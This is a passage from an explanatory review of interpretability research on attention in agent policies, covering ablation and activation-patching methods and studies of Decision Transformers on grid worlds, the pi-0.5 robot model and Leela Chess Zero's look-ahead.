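| Replace the sign's value | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −4, 1, 1 | −1.5 |
| Remove the head | – | – | 0 |

Masking a token's score tests whether the head depends on that token, but it also increases the weights on the other tokens, which may itself change the behaviour, as in the earlier example of removing a sink. Zeroing the token's value removes only that token's contribution and keeps the weights fixed.

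Replacing the value with one from another episode tests whether the token's content matters. If later layers make the agent turn left whenever the head's output is positive, the agent in the example still turns left after masking or zeroing. It turns right only after replacement. A researcher who tried only masking and zeroing would wrongly conclude that the sign of the head's output has no effect on the action.

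Removing a head usually means setting its output to zero. Kadem and Zheng describe an alternative, mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. If left and right signs are equally common in the example, that average is 0.5. Mean ablation keeps this constant part, which later layers may rely on, and removes only what varies with the sign.

The results of removing heads can contradict an attention map. Kadem and Zheng report that in language studies, heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important. But the Markov heads in Zhao and colleagues' hopper policy were as important as their maps suggested.

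Activation patching compares two runs whose inputs differ in one detail. The researcher copies the activations of one component, such as a head, a layer or a single token's residual stream, from the second run into the first and measures how much the output changes. If copying a head's output from a run with a right-pointing sign makes the agent turn right, that head carries the information about the sign.

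### A Decision Transformer with one timestep of context

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom and Colognese, 2023) examines a small Decision Transformer on Dynamic Obstacles, a grid world in which the agent must reach a green square while obstacles move at random. The agent sees only part of the grid. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, while hitting a wall or an obstacle earns -1 and ends the episode. The model was trained on recordings of another agent that was still learning the task by reinforcement learning.

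He trained models with context windows of 1, 3 and 9 timesteps, and varied the number of layers, the number of heads and the length of the vectors. He compared how well the models played when given a high return-to-go. He analyzed the one that seemed to do well most reliably, which had one layer, two heads and a single timestep of context. He doesn't report scores for the other models, so we can't tell how much a longer window helped or hurt.

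One timestep may have been enough because the recorded reinforcement-learning agent, according to the project's documentation (also titled *Decision Transformer Interpretability*), responded only to the latest timestep. A longer history could therefore help predict the agent's actions mainly by showing how far its training had progressed, and the return-to-go already gives some of that information.

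With one timestep of context, the network's input is only a return-to-go token and a state token, so each head's attention map for a decision has just two weights. Bloom also left out layer normalisation, which let him split the network's preference for one action over another into contributions from the embeddings, each head and the feed-forward network.

The model's behaviour depends on the return-to-go. At 0.9 it heads for the goal and avoids obstacles, while at −1 it avoids the goal and no longer avoids obstacles. Bloom removed one component at a time by mean ablation, and found similar results when he used zeros:

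| Component removed | Return-to-go | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Enters the goal when approaching from the top |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Walks into obstacles |
| Feed-forward network | −1 | Enters the goal when approaching from the left |

Bloom also worked out how Head 1 prevents collisions. The return-to-go token's vector favours moving forward over turning right. When anything other than empty space is directly ahead, the head shifts its attention from that token to the state token. This removes the return-to-go token's contribution towards moving forward, and if an obstacle is ahead, the state token's contribution also opposes moving forward.

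The goal square triggers the same shift, and Head 1's output also counts against moving forward there. At a high return-to-go, the agent still enters the goal because other parts of the network outweigh this head. A map of Head 1 could therefore look much the same in front of an obstacle as in front of the goal, even though the agent avoids the obstacle and enters the goal.

An attention map would also not show most of the model's wall avoidance, which comes from the state token's embedding and reaches the output without passing through an attention head. Bloom estimates that the cell directly ahead changes the model's preference for moving forward over turning right by −3.17 if it contains a wall, +0.14 if an obstacle and +1.42 if the goal. These values partly reflect the input encoding, which used 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal. The network therefore received similar inputs for the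 two, and early versions avoided both.

Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. He illustrates the ablations with individual situations and doesn't count how often each ablation changed the agent's behaviour. He also tuned the training to make the model easier to interpret, and warns that a larger context window would add complexity.

### MemoryDT

Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, did have to use its history. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023) describes this Decision Transformer, which was trained on a MiniGrid memory task like the one in Strauss and colleagues' study. The object to match is a key or a ball, and the agent chooses at the end of a corridor. MemoryDT has three layers of eight heads, and its window of nine timesteps contains 26 tokens, since the last action isn't known yet. The training recordings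 came from a recurrent agent, and Bloom made two thirds of the episodes much more random to add variety.

In one first-layer head, the state and action tokens attend to the observation from the start of the episode, when the return-to-go is 0.9. On the usual route, only this observation shows which object to match. It is the fifth of nine observations in the window, apparently because padding fills the earlier places, so it isn't at the first position, where attention sinks often form.

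After the return-to-go changed to 0, the state tokens still attended to the starting observation, but later action and return-to-go tokens now attended to one particular return-to-go token. The attention maps from before and after the change show the same trajectory, so a researcher who plotted only one could mistake an effect of the target reward for a fixed pattern of attention to the history.

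Bloom then changed the key in the starting observation to a ball, and the network went from being nearly indifferent between left and right to strongly preferring right. He used activation patching, copying activations between the two runs, to show that the information about the object moved directly from the starting observation to the token that predicts the turn. This agrees with the direct connection in the map, although Bloom doesn't identify the head that carries the information.

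Patching the return-to-go gave a less clear result. The feed-forward network in one layer recovered 87% of the difference between the two runs, but the one in the next layer recovered none of it. Bloom suspected he might have made a mistake, and noted that such edits can put the network in states it never encountered in training. He described the work as mostly "model psychology" and wrote that it had not yet produced any well-understood circuits.

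*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023), a follow-up later that year, tested how the network represents the object it has to match. It found a direction in embedding space that separates keys from balls at the positions where the agent might see that object. Changing the object in the first observation usually reversed the network's preferred turn. The Deep Transformer Q-Network's beacon maps were not tested this way.

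Bloom and Bailey then tried to produce the same reversal without removing the original object. They added two decoys of the opposite type to the first observation, at positions where the direction was also present. The decoys mostly produced 80% to 90% of the effect of changing the object itself. Changing the embedding along this direction, without decoys, had a similar effect.

The reversal often failed when the return-to-go was high and the targets were in one particular arrangement. This may be related to an odd behavior Bloom had described earlier. In one of the four versions of the task, the agent reaches the end of the corridor, turns around to look at the first object again and then chooses correctly, so it doesn't have to remember the object for long.

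These experiments show that the network uses the first object to choose a turn. But Bloom and Bailey changed the embedding before it reached any attention layer, so the experiments don't show which heads carry the information. They still listed the circuit analysis as future work in October 2023, and there seems to be no later account of MemoryDT's circuits.

### The first and last action tokens in pi-0.5

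The most thorough interventions on a policy's attention come from work on pi-0.5, a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its action network has 18 layers and plans 50 future actions together. It starts from random noise and refines the whole plan over 10 steps. The robot carries out the first five actions, and then the model makes a new plan.

Attention between the 50 action tokens connects parts of a plan, as in a diffusion planner, rather than moments in the past. Earlier researchers noticed that the first and last action tokens attract a lot of attention and called them "radial action sinks". In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two tokens behave like the sinks in language models, which have small value vectors and little effect on the output. They used one trained version of the model on five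 simulated kitchen tasks, and they don't present the model as a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Averaged over all layers and three stages of the refinement, the two endpoints received 5.4% of the attention on action tokens. An even split across the 50 tokens would give them 4.0%. In individual cases, their share ranged from 2.4 percentage points below an even split to 11.7 above it.

The small excess comes from positional encoding, which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. In the first layer, at the noisiest stage, removing this rotation lowered the endpoints' share from 7.2% to exactly 4.0%. When the researchers gave the two extreme positions to tokens in the middle of the plan, the excess moved to those tokens, although their content had not changed.

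In deeper layers, removing the rotation from the current layer alone often made little difference, because earlier layers had already built positional information into the tokens. In layer 12, halfway through the refinement, the share returned to 4.0% only when the researchers also removed the rotation from the action tokens in all earlier layers. Editing only one layer would have wrongly suggested that position didn't explain the attention there.

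The endpoints' value vectors were about as long as those of other action tokens, and their contributions to the attention output were about 50% larger than average. The researchers then edited tokens in every layer and ran 250 episodes with each edit:

| Edit | Action tokens | Successes out of 250 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 113 | – |
| Mask the scores | First and last | 121 | +3.2 |
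| Zero the values | First and last | 120 | +2.8 |
| Replace the values | First and last | 104 | −3.6 |
| Replace the values | Third and fourth | 42 | −28.4 |
| Replace the values | Third and fifth | 50 | −25.2 |

The replacement value vectors came from another starting observation of the same task and were scaled to the original length, so that only the direction changed. Replacing the endpoints' values with those from two other observations lowered success by 7.2 and 3.2 points. The policy evidently doesn't need the endpoints' values for most of its successes, but wrong values in the interior tokens seriously impair its performance.

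The size of the change in the executed actions doesn't explain this difference. With the two other source observations, replacing the endpoint values changed the executed actions more than replacing the interior values did, yet it reduced the number of successes far less.

It is still unclear whether position in the plan explains the results. The robot carries out the third, fourth and fifth actions but never the last one, so the interior edits affect two executed actions and the endpoint edits affect only one. Replacing two interior tokens for actions the robot never carries out, such as those in the middle of the plan, would separate the effect of position from that of execution, but the researchers haven't run this test. They also report no results for masking or zeroing the third and fourth tokens, so the large drop may come from misleading information rather than from the loss of information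 the policy needs.

The effects also differed between tasks, which the totals don't show. The endpoint replacement in the table lowered success at opening a cabinet by 18 points but raised success at opening a drawer by 14. Replacing the third and fourth tokens reduced successes at moving an object into a cabinet from 34 to 1 out of 50, but successes at opening a drawer only from 30 to 28.

### The start token in pi-0.5

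Another token in pi-0.5, a marker at the start of the model's input, looks much more like an attention sink. In 12 of the 18 layers, it receives more attention than all the image tokens and more than all the language tokens. In the second layer it receives 78% of the attention, and its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

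Zeroing the token's value raised the number of successes from 107 to 140 out of 250, a gain of 13.2 percentage points, although a token like this should have little effect on behaviour. In a second run the gain was 6.0 points, from 114 to 129, and halving the value gave almost the same gain. Zeroing also raised success by 7.6 points on five further tasks, most of which reversed the original ones, such as closing a cabinet instead of opening it.

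Replacing the start token's value with one from a different task left the total at 107. The token therefore seems to add much the same vector whatever the robot sees. It carries almost no information about the scene but still affects the robot's actions. A large attention weight on a short value vector can matter if it adds the same small vector at every step.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues don't know why the robot does better without this vector. In this version of the model, the size of the start token's value affected the size of the robot's movements, but they didn't find this relationship in a second version. They don't claim that removing such tokens would help other policies.

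Masking the start token affected the planned actions much less than zeroing its value did, and raised success by only 3.6 points. Masking increased the other tokens' weights, but this didn't make up for the missing contribution, since masking immediately changed the attention layer's output about twice as much as zeroing did. The later layers and refinement steps must have treated the two changes differently, so the size of a change inside one layer doesn't predict its effect on the action.

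### Attention patterns that ignore the observation

The researchers also replaced each head's whole pattern of attention between action tokens with its average weights by distance. A token then always gave one fixed relative weight to the token one place ahead, another to the token two places ahead, and so on, whatever the robot saw. They calculated these averages on other tasks and left attention to the images and the instruction unchanged.

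On three tasks, the robot with the fixed pattern succeeded in 64 of 150 attempts, compared with 58 for the ordinary model. Spreading the weight evenly over the action tokens reduced successes to 6, and shuffling the averages among the different distances reduced them to 5. The heads therefore need to favour the right distances, but on these tasks they don't need to adjust that preference to the scene.

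This is a reason not to read too much into how a map changes between episodes, since such changes may be real and still have little effect on success. On two other tasks, however, the fixed pattern lowered successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21 out of 50. Attention that responds to the scene may matter more in those tasks, or the averages may suit them badly.

The findings may also depend on the design of pi-0.5. The researchers found no excess attention on the endpoints in SmolVLA, a smaller robot model that has no start token and whose action tokens can't attend to later ones. The most heavily attended token before the actions described the robot's own position. It carried information, since replacing its value with one from another example changed the actions about as much as starting from different noise. The comparison used only eight combinations of artificial observations and noise,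 and the researchers didn't test whether the edits affected success.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest evidence for the role of a single attention weight comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. The full engine searches through possible moves, but the researchers used only the network, which chooses a move in one forward pass. Each of the 64 squares is a token, so an attention map shows connections between squares rather than time steps.

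Leela originally received earlier board positions as well as the current one. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned the network to use only the current position, and it played equally well. The attention they studied therefore can't be memory of past moves. When they describe one head as moving information "backward in time", they mean time within a possible future.

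"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether Leela's network takes its own next move into account when choosing the current one. It uses puzzles with one winning line that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network didn't. Each puzzle was paired with a slightly altered board, where the change affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Activation patching with these altered boards should therefore isolate information about the position that Leela computes and the weaker network doesn't.

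In the puzzles, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers patched one square at a time and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, patching the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55.

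They then patched the output of one head at a time, and a head in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. Its attention entry from the first move's destination to the second move's destination was the largest of its 4,096 entries in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting just this entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

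Here Jenner and colleagues used the map to identify a specific connection, and cutting it changed the move as predicted. The control also rules out the possibility that the head is simply sensitive to any disturbance. But the large effect appeared in only some puzzles, and they do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection, and the results were weaker in the remaining puzzles.

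*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the patching and the single-entry attention edit on what it calls forgotten puzzles. It tests whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or works normally until something else in the network overrides it. The paper's subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead," points to the second explanation. If so, a researcher could correctly identify a head's function and still fail to predict the network's move.

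### What interventions can get wrong

An edit can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The resulting change in behaviour shows how the network responds to that unfamiliar state, which may differ from what the edited part usually does. Zeroing a value or a head's output carries this risk when it is never normally close to zero. Mean ablation reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the average of a signal for left and a signal for right may be unlike either one.

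Replacing a value with one from a real episode usually keeps the policy closer to its normal operation, but the new value can contradict the current situation. In the pi-0.5 experiments, the replacement values came from observations at the start of a task. Late in an episode, they could reflect a plan to reach for an object the robot is already holding. Jenner and colleagues reduced this problem by making very small changes to the chess board. Changing only the colour of the cue in a memory task would have the same advantage.

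Backup heads can make an important head look unimportant when it is removed. They take over only when another head is missing, unlike the redundant heads described earlier. For example, a later head that normally contributes little might read the cue itself once the usual head's signal is gone. Kadem and Zheng note that later components can compensate in this way.

Removing heads in groups can reveal backup heads, but the number of combinations grows quickly. MemoryDT has 24 heads, which form 276 pairs, and Leela has 360 heads, which form more than 64,000. Patching may help because a head that receives a misleading signal still produces an output, so a backup that responds to a missing signal may not take over.

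Repeated runs of the same policy can also give different results. Zheng, Lin and colleagues ran the unedited pi-0.5 three times on the same 250 starting situations and counted 107, 113 and 114 successes. Two runs gave different outcomes in 7% to 11% of episodes, although the researchers had fixed the random seeds. The graphics processor doesn't always add up attention terms in the same order, so the robot's actions can differ slightly, and a tiny difference can decide whether it makes contact with an object.

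They therefore compared each edit only with an unedited policy from the same run. Zeroing the start token gave 140 successes, 13.2 points above the baseline from that run. Using another run's baseline of 114 would have reduced the gain to 10.4 points.

Even comparisons made within a single run can vary from one run to the next. In one run, replacing the endpoint values lowered success by 6.4 points (p = 0.036). In a repeat with the same replacement values, the drop was 3.6 points (p = 0.25). A researcher with only one of these runs might have reported either that the endpoints matter or that there was no clear effect, depending on the run.
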